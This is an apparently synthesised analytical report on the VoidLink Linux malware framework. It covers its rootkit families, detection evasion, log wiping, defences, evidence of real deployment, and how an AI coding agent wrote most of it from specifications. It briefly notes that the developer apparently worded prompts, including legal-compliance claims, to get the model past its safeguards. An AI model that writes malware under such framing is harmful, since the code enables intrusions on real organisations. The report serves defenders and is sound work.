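Sysdig found that the implant sets its timing by counting the security products it has recognised and switching to a cautious mode if there is at least one. Check Point's phrase "risk score" suggests a fuller calculation, which other modules may use.

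It is also unclear how much the cautious mode slows the implant's contact with its server. The longest delay and the random variation both increase, but the basic delay gets shorter, which Sysdig does not explain.

VoidLink can also miss security products, because it recognises them by the names of their programs and folders. Sysdig says that its commercial product does not use the name on VoidLink's list. VoidLink would classify a machine protected only by an unrecognised product as unmonitored.

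Check Point found that another module times the implant's contact with the server to fit the machine's normal workload. It measures processor, memory and network use, notes which programs are running, and can take working hours and quiet periods into account. A message that would stand out at three in the morning, when an office system is normally idle, might go unnoticed at noon.

### Three families of rootkit

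Administrators list what is running on a Linux machine with tools that request data from the kernel and display the result. A rootkit interferes at some point in this process, so the tool still appears to work but its list is incomplete.

VoidLink has three types of rootkit. Elastic's *Hooked on Linux* describes how attackers moved from one type to the next as defenders caught up. Library-level rootkits appeared in the early 2000s, kernel-module rootkits became common from the middle of that decade, and eBPF rootkits followed in the late 2010s.

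| Family | Where it works | Main advantage for the intruder | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library-level | In shared code that ordinary programs use | Fairly simple, and leaves the kernel alone | Affects only programs that load the malicious library, and is easier to find |
| Kernel module | Inside the kernel, as an add-on of the kind normally used for drivers | Can deceive almost any program on the machine | Has to fit the kernel version, and a mistake can crash the machine |
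| eBPF | Inside the kernel, as a small program that the kernel checks first | Escapes many checks that look for kernel modules | Needs high privileges, and is lost at a restart unless something reloads it |

eBPF is a legitimate Linux feature that lets privileged users run small programs inside the kernel, for example to filter network traffic or measure performance. Many security products use it too, so its presence on a machine is not suspicious in itself.

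The risk of crashes matters to an intruder who wants to stay for months, because a server that suddenly fails attracts an administrator's attention. A rootkit may also stop working after a kernel update.

VoidLink chooses its rootkit mainly by kernel version. Check Point and Downing roughly agree that it uses the library-level rootkit on kernels older than 4.0, a kernel module on later ones, and eBPF from version 5.5 if the machine supports it. Sysdig instead says that version 5 kernels get a module and an eBPF program together. Elastic Security Labs found a module written for kernel 3.10, although under Check Point's rule a kernel that old would get the library-level rootkit.

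VoidLink was changing quickly, so some of these differences probably come from different versions. Versions cannot explain all of them, because Sysdig's samples included the file that Downing studied.

Elastic's files show why the developer combined two kinds of rootkit. Linux's two common tools for listing network connections get their information from the kernel in different ways, so a rootkit that hides connections from one may not hide them from the other. The developer first tried to hide connections from both tools with the kernel module, but this made the system unstable. An eBPF program was then used for the second tool, and Elastic found ten successive versions of that program. Elastic has rarely seen the two kinds of rootkit combined in real attacks.

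### Kernel components made to order

Linux machines run many different kernel versions, and a module compiled for one often won't load on another. Sysdig compared how earlier rootkits dealt with this:

- **Krasue** carries seven ready-made rootkits, which cover only certain kernels.
- **Drovorub** has one ready-made module and works on few kernels.
- **Diamorphine** compiles its module on the victim's machine, which needs programming tools that a server may not have.

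VoidLink's C2 server builds the rootkit component for each target from a description that the implant sends. The developer can therefore update the rootkit on the server without replacing the implants already in place.

Sysdig says this method supports "unlimited kernels", which goes beyond the evidence. Elastic's files show the developer testing on systems from CentOS 7, released in 2014, to Ubuntu 22.04. Covering that wide range took several rewrites. The method also requires the implant to reach the server. An implant that can't must run without the component, unless it is the larger build, which includes its own.

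### At least four generations

Elastic identified at least four generations of the rootkit. The first was for CentOS 7 and used an old, well-known method of intercepting requests to the kernel. Newer kernels blocked parts of that method, so the second generation worked differently. Elastic considers the third ready for production. It can start hiding chosen programs and connections as soon as it loads, without further commands.

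In comments, the developer calls the module's most recent version "Ultimate Stealth v5". It waits a few seconds after loading before it hides anything, which may help it evade security tools that check modules only as they load. It can also keep chosen programs running when an administrator tries to stop them, without showing an error.

All generations pose as a driver from the chip maker AMD. This is a good disguise on cloud servers, where such drivers are common, but Elastic points out that the driver's name is a strong sign of infection on a machine without AMD hardware.

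The rewrites show that kernel updates hinder rootkit developers. VoidLink's developer found a way around each change, but a company that still runs old kernels lets an intruder use methods that newer kernels block.

### Disguised network traffic

A rootkit on an infected server cannot hide the server's messages from a firewall elsewhere on the network, so VoidLink also has to make those messages look harmless.

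Encryption keeps an observer from reading messages, but it doesn't hide that a server is exchanging data with an unfamiliar machine. According to Check Point, VoidLink can disguise stolen files as images, parts of web pages or messages between ordinary web services.

The disguised messages still go to a C2 server, and Downing found one such server's address inside the implant. Defenders can block that address or search old network records for it. The operator can move to another server, so the address is more useful for finding past infections than for preventing new ones. Talos has also published signatures for detecting VoidLink on a network, but does not say how often they succeed.

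A company that knows what each server normally does can also notice when one behaves unusually. For example, even ordinary web traffic is worth investigating if it comes from a database server that has never needed to visit websites.

The rootkit also has a hidden channel for receiving orders, which uses the same kind of message as the "ping" test. Sysdig notes that an operator can use it when the main connection is blocked. A machine normally answers a ping, but Elastic found that the rootkit discards the messages carrying its orders without replying. A monitoring system that matches pings to replies could notice the missing reply. However, many firewalls also block pings, so a missing reply doesn't prove that the rootkit is present.

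### Resisting analysis

Check Point found that VoidLink checks whether anyone has altered its code in memory, and looks for monitoring tools and for debuggers, which researchers often use to pause malware and see what it is doing. It can also keep parts of its code encrypted except while they are running, so that memory scanners are less likely to recognise them. If it detects tampering, it deletes itself.

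The rootkit searches for investigators' tools every few seconds, which Elastic says Linux rootkits rarely do. The latest version only records that it has found one, but the CentOS 7 version can then pause its hiding or destroy itself.

An investigator who starts a debugger on an infected server could therefore lose the evidence. It is safer to copy the machine's memory and disk first and study the copies.

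These features may have slowed researchers down, but several companies described VoidLink in detail within weeks. The debug symbols in some samples and the verbose messages that Downing found made their work easier. The messages describe the program's actions in plain words and give defenders distinctive text to search for.

The samples may have been unfinished builds, so these leftovers are weaker evidence about the versions used in attacks. But the source code and plans exposed in an open directory on the developer's server revealed far more than any sample did. VoidLink's hiding features only protect an implant on a victim's machine, so they could not prevent this exposure, which Check Point Research blames on the developer's own security failures.

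### Erasing traces

Investigators use a Linux system's records of logins, commands and errors to work out what an intruder did. Check Point found that VoidLink can delete these records along with its own files. It overwrites the files with random data to prevent recovery.

One of VoidLink's anti-forensics plugins removes only the log entries that contain chosen words, which is harder to notice than an empty log. Another changes the dates on files, so an investigator may put events in the wrong order or overlook a recently added file.

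Sysdig also found a self-destruct command that clears the rootkit's settings, wipes logs and command histories, and deletes the implant. An operator who suspects discovery could use it to leave investigators very little evidence.

Deleting evidence can attract attention. In an April 2026 article on detecting Linux rootkits, Elastic explains that overwriting a file makes recovery harder but is also "noisier", because programs on most Linux systems rarely do it. Sudden gaps in a log are also suspicious.

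Companies can protect their logs by having each server immediately send copies to another machine. An intruder who controls only the original server can then delete the local log but not the copy.

### How well the hiding works

Traditional antivirus software compares files with signatures, which are patterns from known malware. VoidLink is hard to detect this way because the operator can generate new implants and the server can build new rootkit components. The loaders also run downloaded code in memory, so a scanner that only examines files on disk would miss the implant.

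Elastic tested how fragile signatures are, using ten other Linux rootkits and the antivirus engines on VirusTotal. On average, about 30 of 66 engines recognised the original files. After Elastic changed each file by a single byte without affecting how it worked, the average fell to 18. Another simple change reduced it to 10.

This test shows that a clean antivirus scan is weak evidence that a Linux server has no rootkit. However, the test did not include VoidLink, and the engines on VirusTotal may perform differently from the full products that companies install.

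Runtime monitoring is more promising because it records what programs do. Programs must go through the kernel to open a connection, run code from memory or load a module, and monitoring software can record those requests. Sysdig concludes that VoidLink is "detectable with runtime monitoring" despite its sophistication. Sysdig sells such monitoring, but it also points to Falco, a free tool whose standard rules cover the way the loaders run programs in memory, so anyone with the samples can check this.

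Falco is also one of the products VoidLink looks for, but recognising Falco doesn't mean VoidLink can evade it. Slowing down helps with a port scan, because a monitoring tool may raise an alarm only after many connections in a short time. It helps much less with loading a kernel module, because even a single load is suspicious on many servers.

The best time to detect VoidLink is early in an infection. Once a rootkit is running in the kernel, it may interfere with the information that security software receives, but it can't alter or block alerts that have already left the machine.

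Elastic reached a similar conclusion from the rootkit's source code. The kernel module, the eBPF program, the hidden channel and the script that restarts the rootkit each leave different traces, so every extra method of hiding gives defenders something else to look for.

No published source measures how often defenders detect VoidLink in real networks. Talos found victims, so VoidLink did not always stay hidden, but nobody knows how many intrusions went unnoticed. Sysdig and Elastic show that teams with the right monitoring can detect VoidLink, but many companies may not have that monitoring.

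### Refusing unsigned kernel modules

Module signing is one of the strongest defences against VoidLink's kernel module. A module's publisher signs it digitally, and the kernel checks the signature against a list of trusted keys. If a company enforces signing, the kernel loads only modules with a valid signature.

An intruder with full control of a machine might try to replace the kernel with one that skips this check. Secure Boot makes that harder by checking the signatures of the software that starts the machine, including the kernel.

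A related feature, lockdown, limits what even an administrator can do to a running kernel. Its "integrity" mode blocks unsigned modules, according to Linux Magazine's *Securing the Linux kernel with lockdown mode*. Debian's manual says that on many machines lockdown turns on automatically with Secure Boot. Linux man-pages' *kernel_lockdown(7)* dates the feature to Linux 5.4, so older systems such as CentOS 7 lack it.

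VoidLink's C2 server can build a module that fits the target's kernel, but the module will not pass signature checks unless the attackers have also obtained a trusted signing key.

Module signing does not stop the other two families. A library-level rootkit never enters the kernel, and Elastic warns that eBPF rootkits can avoid Secure Boot's restrictions on kernel modules.

Lockdown may still help against VoidLink's eBPF program. Elastic found that the program needs to write into other programs' memory, and the monitoring software company Datadog lists this ability among those that lockdown blocks. The program should therefore fail on a machine with this restriction, though none of the VoidLink analyses reports testing this.

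Elastic also recommends a setting that keeps unprivileged users from loading eBPF programs. This is probably less useful because, according to Elastic's own research, eBPF rootkits usually need high privileges anyway. The setting would not stop an intruder who already has them.

### Watching for modules and eBPF programs

Companies that depend on unsigned drivers cannot enforce kernel module signing, but they can still record every module that loads. A production server tends to use the same modules for months, so a new one is unusual. Elastic recommends investigating any unexpected module immediately.

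Elastic advises recording requests to the kernel to load a module, because this catches the module whichever program loads it. A rule that watches only for the standard commands administrators normally use would miss malware that makes the request directly.

eBPF needs separate monitoring because its programs do not appear in the list of modules. It also causes more false alarms, since security and performance tools load eBPF programs all the time. A company first has to learn which ones its own tools use. After that, an unfamiliar program is a useful warning, especially on a server that normally uses no eBPF at all.

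The effort is worthwhile beyond VoidLink. *LinkPro*, a report by the French security company Synacktiv, describes another Linux backdoor that uses eBPF to hide itself. Synacktiv found the backdoor while investigating an intrusion into systems hosted on AWS.

Third, to detect a library-level rootkit, defenders need to monitor the settings that control which libraries Linux loads. These settings seldom change on a stable server, so an unexpected change is worth investigating.

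Splunk, a Cisco company that makes log analysis software, publishes a collection of detection rules called *VoidLink Cloud-Native Linux Malware*. The rules cover modules, libraries and attempts to escape from containers. The collection is best seen as a starting point, because most of its 16 rules look for behaviour that other malware shares and two are for Windows, although all the VoidLink samples researchers have analysed are for Linux.

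### Comparing independent views

If a rootkit hides a program from one tool but another still lists it, an administrator can detect the rootkit by comparing the two lists. Elastic calls this kind of comparison one of the most effective ways to detect VoidLink. Administrators can compare lists of network connections and kernel modules in the same way.

VoidLink's design makes some mismatches between network tools likely. Its kernel module and eBPF program hide connections from different tools, and each keeps its own record of what to hide. If only one of them is running, or if their records differ, a connection may appear in one tool's list but not in another's.

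A match between the two lists is less informative than a mismatch, because both tools may query the same part of the kernel, and a rootkit can then return the same false results to both. Ordinary activity can also cause a mismatch, because programs start and stop between one list and the next. Administrators should repeat the comparison before drawing a conclusion.

Evidence from outside an infected server is more reliable than the server's own tools. For example, a firewall may have recorded a connection that those tools do not show. Splunk recommends combining information from Linux machines, containers, Kubernetes and the cloud provider's logs. An intruder would have to gain control of several systems to falsify all of it.

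Investigators can also start the machine from a separate, trusted disk so that the rootkit is not running while they examine the files. But restarting erases anything stored only in memory, which may include the implant. Elastic therefore also recommends examining the kernel's memory, which investigators need to copy before they restart.

### Restricting containers and replacing credentials

Containers share their host's kernel, so a container with permission to load kernel modules can install a rootkit that affects the whole host. Ordinary containers lack this permission, but administrators sometimes give a container extra privileges because a program needs one of them, or to save time.

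Sysdig advises companies to forbid privileged containers and restrict access to the interface that controls Docker. These restrictions give VoidLink's plugins fewer ways to escape from the container and deny the implant the privileges it needs to install a kernel module or an eBPF program. Unlike monitoring, they work even if nobody notices the intrusion.

Companies that find VoidLink also need to cancel and reissue their credentials, since copied keys still work after the implant is gone. VoidLink can erase the records of what it took, so a company can rarely prove that a particular key is safe and should assume that the intruder has every credential that was on the machine.

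Administrators should move the work to a clean machine before they replace the credentials, because an intruder can also steal new keys put on a server that still has a hidden implant. Moving the work is fairly easy in a cloud. They should then create the new credentials from a computer that the intruder has not reached.

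## Whether VoidLink has been used against real organisations

Warnings about new malware often run together four claims, each of which needs stronger evidence than the last:

- **It exists.** Researchers have a copy of the program or its source code.
- **It works.** The program does what its developer meant it to do, at least on a test machine.
- **Someone has deployed it.** An operator has run it on another organisation's systems.
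- **It has done documented harm.** There is evidence of a specific loss, such as stolen data, an interrupted service or a ransom payment.

Plenty of malware never reaches a victim. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, collected 405 malware samples that involve AI in some way for *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026). Only 12 had turned up on computers running the company's endpoint protection. Most of the others were proof-of-concept code, security tests or researchers' submissions. The number in real use could be higher, because Unit 42 would miss samples on machines that other companies protect.

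VoidLink exists and works. Only Cisco Talos has reported specific victims, and nobody has published evidence of a specific loss.

### What Check Point saw in January

Check Point Research had seen no infections when it published its first report on 13 January 2026. It had found a working C2 server, and the exposed files later showed that VoidLink was functional by 4 December. Check Point's blog post took the server and control panel as signs that the developers meant VoidLink for "operational use rather than experimentation". That is a reasonable reading of their intentions, but having a server and control panel ready doesn't show that anyone had used VoidLink on a victim.

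The copy uploaded to VirusTotal also doesn't establish whether VoidLink has been used against real organisations. Victims and investigators upload suspicious files there, but malware developers also upload their own to see which antivirus engines detect them. Check Point does not say who uploaded this one.

Check Point found no infections, but that is limited evidence that there were none. A security company mostly sees its own customers' networks, and VoidLink's developer put great effort into hiding the malware, so a small number of infections elsewhere could easily have gone unnoticed.

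### The victims Cisco Talos reported

Four weeks later, Cisco Talos reported "multiple" victims between September 2025 and January 2026. It attributed the earliest cases to an older version of VoidLink. Most victims were in the technology sector and some were in financial services. Talos did not give their number, names or countries.

According to Talos, the intruders logged in with credentials they already had or exploited flaws in the way Java programs rebuild data received over a network. Such a flaw can let an attacker run commands on the server. Talos names one affected product, Apache Dubbo, which connects the parts of large applications. It has high confidence in this account. It also found signs that some intrusions began with malicious documents, but could not obtain any of the documents.

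Once inside, the intruders installed the implant and set up VoidLink C2 servers on machines they had compromised. The implant helped hide itself and the servers. The intruders used these machines to scan the victim's internal network and systems outside it, so one company's server could be used to break into other companies' systems.

This account makes it credible that VoidLink was deployed, because nobody could learn these details from its code alone. But outsiders cannot check the account, because Talos published detection signatures without identifying the files it found on victims' machines. Talos believed the activity involved version 1.0, so the victims may have faced a simpler tool than the one other companies analysed.

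Talos does not report stolen data, ransom demands or interrupted services. An organisation with an intruder on its servers still has to investigate, rebuild machines and replace credentials, but Talos does not describe that work.

Later publications that mention the victims mostly repeat Talos. *New threat actor UAT-9921 deploys VoidLink against enterprise sectors* (Paganini, 2026) summarises Talos's findings for a security news site. Malpedia also associates the group's targets with critical infrastructure and the "internet of things", meaning connected devices such as cameras and sensors. Talos had only remarked that both rely heavily on Linux, and did not report victims of either kind.

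### The group behind the intrusions

Talos tracks the intruders as UAT-9921. It has medium confidence that they have been active since at least 2019, though not necessarily with VoidLink. Malpedia gives the 2019 date without that qualification.

Malpedia also calls the group "China-nexus", a label that security companies use for groups they link to China. Talos says only that the group knows Chinese, based on the language of the framework, the code comments and the planning documents. This is stronger evidence about the developer than about the people who used the tool. The Chinese control panel is better evidence about the operators, since they would have to read it, but none of this connects them to a government.

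The operators may have been close to the developer. Talos found that they had source code for VoidLink's kernel modules, as well as tools for controlling implants without the C2 server. Talos took this as a sign of inside knowledge.

Sysdig found source code for the rootkit in one build of the implant, and a complete script inside the malware for sending commands directly to the rootkit. These findings suggest a simpler explanation, since someone who had only bought or received VoidLink could have had both. Talos may have seen more than these files, and it left open how separate the developers and operators were.

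Talos saw no sign that the operators used AI during the intrusions, although the developer had relied on it heavily. The developer and the operators may be different people, or one person may have found AI useful for programming but preferred to carry out intrusions by hand.

### Attacks or authorised tests

Talos said it could not rule out that the activity was part of red team exercises, because VoidLink has oversight features. How the intruders got in doesn't help decide the question, since red teams also use exploits and previously obtained credentials.

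According to Talos, the operators scanned entire Class C networks, which are blocks of 256 addresses. A client normally gives testers permission to examine a defined set of systems. In a public cloud, neighbouring addresses can belong to unrelated customers, so scanning a whole block may mean probing companies that never agreed to a test.

Talos also concluded from the scanning that the operators were not targeting particular organisations, whereas a red team knows its client before it starts. The concentration of victims in the technology sector is consistent with this, because technology companies run many internet-facing servers, which a broad search would tend to find.

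This argument is weakened because Talos does not say whether the blocks were on the public internet or inside victims' private networks, where a tester might well have permission to scan everything. Unauthorised intrusions still seem more likely, mainly because the operators also scanned outside the networks they had entered. But Talos, which saw the evidence first-hand, did not rule out an authorised test.

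If the reported attacks were tests, someone has deployed VoidLink, but perhaps only with the consent of the systems' owners, and the "victims" were clients. Paganini's article doesn't mention this possibility, so its readers would think it certain that the attacks were real.

### Elastic's evidence of operational use

Elastic Security Labs inferred from its data dump that operators were using VoidLink's rootkit on real targets. Its main evidence is two Alibaba Cloud addresses in the usage examples of a control script. The script sends commands to an infected machine, so the addresses might belong to victims.

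However, Elastic's own list of findings labels both addresses as the operator's. Sysdig and Downing each found that one of them was the address of VoidLink's C2 server. The developer may have tested the rootkit on servers he controlled and copied their addresses into the examples. The C2 server could also have been running on a hacked machine, since Talos saw UAT-9921 set up servers that way, but nothing in Elastic's analysis shows this.

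Elastic mentions several other clues:

- A script reloads the rootkit when the machine restarts, and looks for implants running only in memory so that the rootkit can hide them. This shows that the developer expected to use the parts together.
- The dump contains modules compiled for particular kernels. They show testing on real systems, which could have been the developer's own.
- One version of the control script can find a rootkit again after a previous operator has changed its access settings. The developer apparently expected several people to share infected machines.
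- The CentOS 7 module copes with kernel functions whose names vary from build to build. Elastic thinks the developers met this problem during real deployment, but it also says that anyone who writes modules for CentOS 7 will know it.

All of these clues fit a tool in active use, but they fit one still being prepared for use almost as well. Elastic's files are strong evidence that the rootkit worked and that its developer tested it, but they add little to Talos's evidence that anyone used it against an organisation.

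### Whether VoidLink was a proof of concept

Talos described VoidLink as a "near-production-ready proof of concept", although a proof of concept is usually a demonstration that something can be done rather than software fit for everyday use. Talos based this description on the development timeline that Check Point had reconstructed. It also noted that most frameworks support Windows and macOS from an early stage, which VoidLink apparently did not.

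Downing wrote that VoidLink "is not a proof of concept" after studying an implant that had a server to connect to and the functions needed for a long intrusion. He does not report any victims, so his judgement is about whether the implant works.

Check Point took a firmer view after its first report. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026*, published on 29 March 2026, called the framework "fully functional" and treated it as proof that AI-assisted development can produce malware ready for deployment.

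Sysdig also saw a mature project and thought the design reflected "operational experience", citing practical features such as resumable downloads and several fallback methods. People learn to want such features after an intrusion goes wrong, but a developer could also have learned about them from published accounts of other malware or from an AI model.

Downing has the stronger argument, partly because Talos itself found that operators had installed VoidLink at several organisations over five months. That makes it more than a demonstration, even if those organisations received an older version. "Unfinished" would be a fairer criticism, but an operator could still steal credentials with the other parts despite the incomplete relaying in Check Point's samples and the faulty exploit.

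### Signs of a Windows version

Talos found "clear indications" that someone had compiled the main implant for Windows. The indications also suggested that this version loads plugins through DLL sideloading, in which a legitimate program loads a malicious library in place of the one it expects. Talos could not obtain a sample to confirm this.

The Talos report is not entirely consistent about Windows support. Talos says in the opening summary that Windows implants exist, but later says that VoidLink does not currently support Windows or macOS. Talos may have meant that the developer had tried a Windows build without making it a regular part of the framework.

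Such a trial would not have been very difficult. Sysdig notes that Zig, the language the implant is written in, has built-in tools for compiling programs for other systems. But VoidLink's rootkits depend on the Linux kernel, and its plugins are Linux object files, so the developer would have had to replace both. A Windows implant without them could still run commands and copy files, but it would lack much of what made researchers notice VoidLink.

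There is much less evidence for the Windows version than for the Linux one. Outside researchers have no copy to examine, and Talos does not say that any of the victims had it.

### Who VoidLink was meant for

Check Point Research suspected that VoidLink had a commercial purpose because of its overall design and thorough documentation, but could not tell whether it was a testing product, a criminal tool or commissioned work.

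A week later, Check Point Research reported that an AI model had written the planning material, which made the documentation less persuasive as evidence. Detailed documents used to suggest that somebody was paying for a team or preparing to support customers, but a developer can now produce hundreds of pages with an AI model without doing either.

If VoidLink is a testing product, that would explain its user roles and its log of operators' actions. Sysdig also thought that parts of the design reflected real red team experience. But none of the analyses identifies a company that offers VoidLink to testers. Its self-spreading plugin would also be awkward in a test, since it could reach machines that the client had not agreed to include. The exposed instructions to the AI model mention legal compliance, but Check Point suspected that the developer added this to make the model more likely to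 help.

The control panel would suit a criminal product because it lets people with modest skills run an intrusion. None of the 35 plugins that Check Point lists encrypts a victim's files for ransom or mines cryptocurrency, so buyers would have to make money in other ways, such as selling stolen credentials. The analyses don't mention any advertisements for VoidLink on criminal forums.

Talos linked the intrusions to a single group, which is consistent with VoidLink having been commissioned by one customer. The oversight features would also be consistent with this if the customer was an organisation whose managers wanted to follow the work. But a product that had only just gone on sale might also have a single known user.

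Check Point's list leaves out a fourth possibility, that the developer built VoidLink for his own group. This would explain the operators' access to source code without requiring a sale or contract. It is hard to test while nobody knows how the developer and UAT-9921 are related.

Criminals also use tools that were developed for lawful purposes, such as Cobalt Strike. Even if VoidLink's developer intended it as a lawful product, someone else who obtained a copy could have used it against the victims Talos reported.

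### Developments since March 2026

As of early December 2026, no company appears to have reported further VoidLink victims, a firmer attribution or a new version since March. None of the published analyses names a suspect or mentions an arrest.

The operators may have abandoned VoidLink after several companies explained how to detect it. They may instead have changed it so much that researchers no longer recognise it, which would be easier if an AI model could rewrite the code for them. Victims may also have kept quiet, since companies often don't disclose which malware they found after an intrusion.

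## How VoidLink was built

Check Point Research's second report, dated 20 January 2026, is based mainly on the developer's open directory. The directory contained source code, plans, and some of the instructions given to the AI that wrote most of VoidLink.

### The leaked files

The developer used TRAE SOLO, an AI coding agent that can plan a program, write its files and test them with fairly little supervision. It is the paid tier of TRAE, a programming environment from the Chinese company ByteDance. Check Point does not name the language model the agent ran on.

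TRAE automatically saves important parts of the user's original instructions in helper files. The developer apparently copied these files to the server along with the source code. Check Point could therefore read the project's earliest instructions, but not the full conversation between the developer and the agent.

The instructions, in Chinese, referred the agent to a text file about the C2 system's architecture and to a small amount of existing code. The agent was to summarize the architecture and write a roadmap for turning the idea into a working framework. The instructions may have been worded to get past the model's safeguards.

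The planning documents filled eleven folders, including ones for designs, coding standards, bug reports, test results and progress reports. The earliest document, dated 27 November 2025, sets out 20 weeks of work for three teams. Check Point also describes the project as a 30-week effort without explaining the difference. The plan may have grown.

A test file dated 4 December showed that VoidLink already worked and had more than 88,000 lines of code. Under the schedule, the three teams would have only just finished their first week. Check Point had also seen new samples gain abilities much faster than planned, and this mismatch led the researchers to look more closely at who had written the plan. The documents were extremely detailed and uniform, as AI-written text often is. *The long-awaited era of sophisticated AI-generated malware has likely begun*, an article from the Israeli business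 news site Calcalist, attributes the gap to the AI model scheduling the work for a human team and then doing it itself.

The test file's total implies more than 12,500 lines of code a day, far more than one person could write by hand. But line counts are a rough measure of work, and AI models can easily produce long code. Check Point does not say whether its researchers counted the lines themselves, or how many came from the developer's existing code. It thinks the existing code was minimal and was later rewritten from end to end, so most of the lines were probably new.

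### Spec-driven development

Check Point calls the developer's method spec-driven development. In outline, it has four steps:

1. The developer describes what the program should do and what rules it must follow.
2. The description becomes a design and a plan, which an AI model can write.
3. The plan is broken into small tasks, with tests that show when each one is finished.
4. An agent writes the code task by task, and the developer checks the results.

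Ordinary software companies also work this way. An agent given only a short request must guess at whatever the request leaves out, and it may guess differently the next time. A detailed specification leaves it less to guess.

VoidLink's plan grouped the tasks into sprints, short periods of work that each end with a working program. If the agent breaks something in a later sprint, the developer can go back to the last working version. Check Point compares the developer's role to that of a product owner, the person on a software team who decides what to build and whether the result is acceptable. The developer was still responsible for testing, fitting the parts together and improving the specifications.

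VoidLink's development seems to have been more organised than most criminals' use of AI. Check Point Research reported in its March digest that people on criminal forums mainly ask a model for malware as if they were typing into a search engine. It attributed VoidLink's quality to a disciplined method combined with security expertise.

The source code is the best evidence that the developer worked from specifications. It follows the leaked coding standards so closely that Check Point saw little room for doubt that the agent had written it to those instructions. The match alone does not show which came first, because an AI model can also write standards that describe finished code. But the standards were already part of the initial roadmap, and Check Point saw the framework grow over the following weeks, so Check Point's explanation is much more likely.

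### Check Point's attempt to repeat the work

Check Point's researchers also tried the method themselves, giving the leaked specifications to a model in the ordinary version of TRAE and telling it to build the framework one sprint at a time. The model began to produce code that resembled VoidLink's in structure and content. The choice of model affected the code's style and quality, but the detailed specifications and strict tests made the results fairly reproducible.

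This experiment makes it credible that an agent wrote VoidLink's code. It is much weaker evidence of who designed the malware, because the researchers started from the finished specifications and did not test whether an agent could have produced them. Those documents would already have contained many of the decisions that made VoidLink unusual.

It is also unclear from the leak how much of VoidLink's design came from the developer and how much from an AI model. The model apparently wrote the plan, but it started from the developer's architecture file, whose contents Check Point has not published. If the file was detailed, a knowledgeable person did much of the designing, but the model did if the file contained only rough ideas.

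Check Point also describes the experiment only briefly. It shows the source files after the second sprint but does not say how many sprints the researchers completed, how long they took or whether the result worked as well as the original. The experiment therefore cannot confirm how quickly the developer built VoidLink. Check Point had good reason to be brief, since a fuller account could help others build the same thing.

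### Signs of AI in the code

Sysdig had suspected AI assistance four days before Check Point published the leaked material. From the compiled programs, it estimated a 70–80% probability that the developer had used AI at all, but it does not explain how it arrived at that number.

Sysdig pointed to several signs that a language model had helped write VoidLink. Debug messages had exactly the same format in every module, and many components were labeled "v3". Sysdig also found template responses with every possible field filled in, and the placeholder name "John Doe", which is common in language models' training data. A careful programmer following a style guide might produce some of this, so it was reasonable to stop short of certainty.

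Sysdig also saw signs of human expertise, such as precise technical comments in Chinese, deep knowledge of the Linux kernel and the deliberate choice of Zig. It concluded that a skilled developer supplied the architecture and security knowledge and used AI to write routine parts faster.

Sysdig raised the possibility of AI involvement before the leak, as The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, noted in January. Check Point's March digest is therefore wrong to call that involvement "invisible" until the leak. The leak did reveal how much AI had done. Sysdig had imagined an assistant for routine code, while the leaked files pointed to an agent that wrote nearly everything.

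Downing found that the startup messages in the implant he studied divide the process into numbered phases up to 8, but skip phase 7 and label two different functions phase 5. He thinks the code came from separate requests to a model and that nobody checked whether the answers fitted together. Sysdig found a similar inconsistency in the rootkit, where two ways of sending commands use different numbers for the same ones.

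A human programmer can also misnumber steps after adding or deleting one, so these mistakes would be weak evidence by themselves. Downing's conclusion that there was little human review can still be consistent with the careful process in the leaked plans. Automated tests catch code that fails, but a wrong label in a message does no harm and is easy to miss unless someone reads the output.

Elastic Security Labs could see more of the process because it had several versions of the rootkit's source code. One file begins with a list of changes in five phases: fixing faults, improving stealth, supporting more systems, improving stability and adding defences. Each fix has its own number. Elastic thinks the phases match a series of requests to a model. Other comments explain things any kernel programmer would know, or record one approach after another, as a model does when reasoning through a problem.

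The same files also show a person at work, most clearly in the repeated repairs to the program that hides network connections. Elastic infers that the developer set the requirements and tested the code on real machines, while the model wrote the code and responded to reports of errors.

Elastic and Sysdig disagree about how much the developer needed to know. Sysdig treats the kernel knowledge in the comments as the developer's own. Elastic thinks someone who understood the ideas but could not write a rootkit from scratch could get a working one by going back and forth with a model.

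The leaked files support Elastic's view. The agent was writing long technical documents in Chinese, so it could have written the Chinese comments too, and the kernel changes mentioned in those comments are public knowledge. But a beginner might still have failed, because the developer had to know what to ask for, set up suitable test machines and recognise when a rootkit was not actually hiding anything.

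Downing and Elastic both published after Check Point's second report, so they may have looked for signs of AI because they expected to find them. Sysdig published before that report, so its estimate, though more tentative than the later analyses, is the best independent support for Check Point's conclusion.

### One developer or several

In January, Check Point said that VoidLink was "likely" the work of one person. Eli Smadja, a group manager at Check Point Research, told The Hacker News that it came from "what appears to be a single actor". The March digest says without qualification that a single developer built VoidLink, but it relies on the same leaked files and gives no new evidence.

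Check Point's claims about the AI's role have also grown stronger. In January, it said that AI had written "almost" all of the malware. Rath (2026) calls VoidLink "fully end-to-end AI-generated" in *Spec-driven malware*, the summary of a talk he was due to give at the Virus Bulletin security conference on 14 October. That description is hard to reconcile with the first account, in which a person supplied the starting material and remained responsible for testing and integration.

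The argument for a single developer rests mostly on the plans. They describe three teams, but if a model invented those teams, the plans aren't evidence that many people were involved. With an agent writing the code, the speed of the work doesn't require a large group either.

This shows that one person could have built VoidLink, but two or three people could also have shared the same agent and server. Three weeks after Check Point's second report, Cisco Talos still wrote that the development seemed to be split into teams. Talos does not give its reasons, but it may have relied on the same plans or on the use of three programming languages. One developer is the simplest explanation, but nobody has published evidence that rules out a small group.

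### Whether it took "under a week"

Check Point's most widely repeated claim is that VoidLink went from an idea to a working implant in under a week. The relevant dates come from several kinds of evidence:

| Date | Event | Basis for the date |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | The earliest known intrusions with VoidLink | Talos's own tracking |
| 27 November 2025 | The earliest leaked plan | Date on the file |
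| 4 December 2025 | A test records a working program with over 88,000 lines | Date on the file |
| Early December 2025 | Someone uploads a compiled copy | VirusTotal submission |
| 13 January 2026 | Check Point describes a working C2 server and a panel with 37 plugins | Published report |

The upload to VirusTotal confirms that a compiled version existed by early December without relying on the dates in the developer's own files, which could be wrong. The start date is less certain because it is based on the oldest plan that happened to leak.

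The test file came exactly seven days after the first plan. Check Point Research uses both "about a week" and "under a week" in the same report. "About a week" is safer, although the implant may have been working for a day or two before the test.

The developer already had notes on the architecture and some code when the agent began to plan, and nobody knows how long those took to write. The week is therefore the time it took to turn existing material into a working program, not the time it took to get there from an idea.

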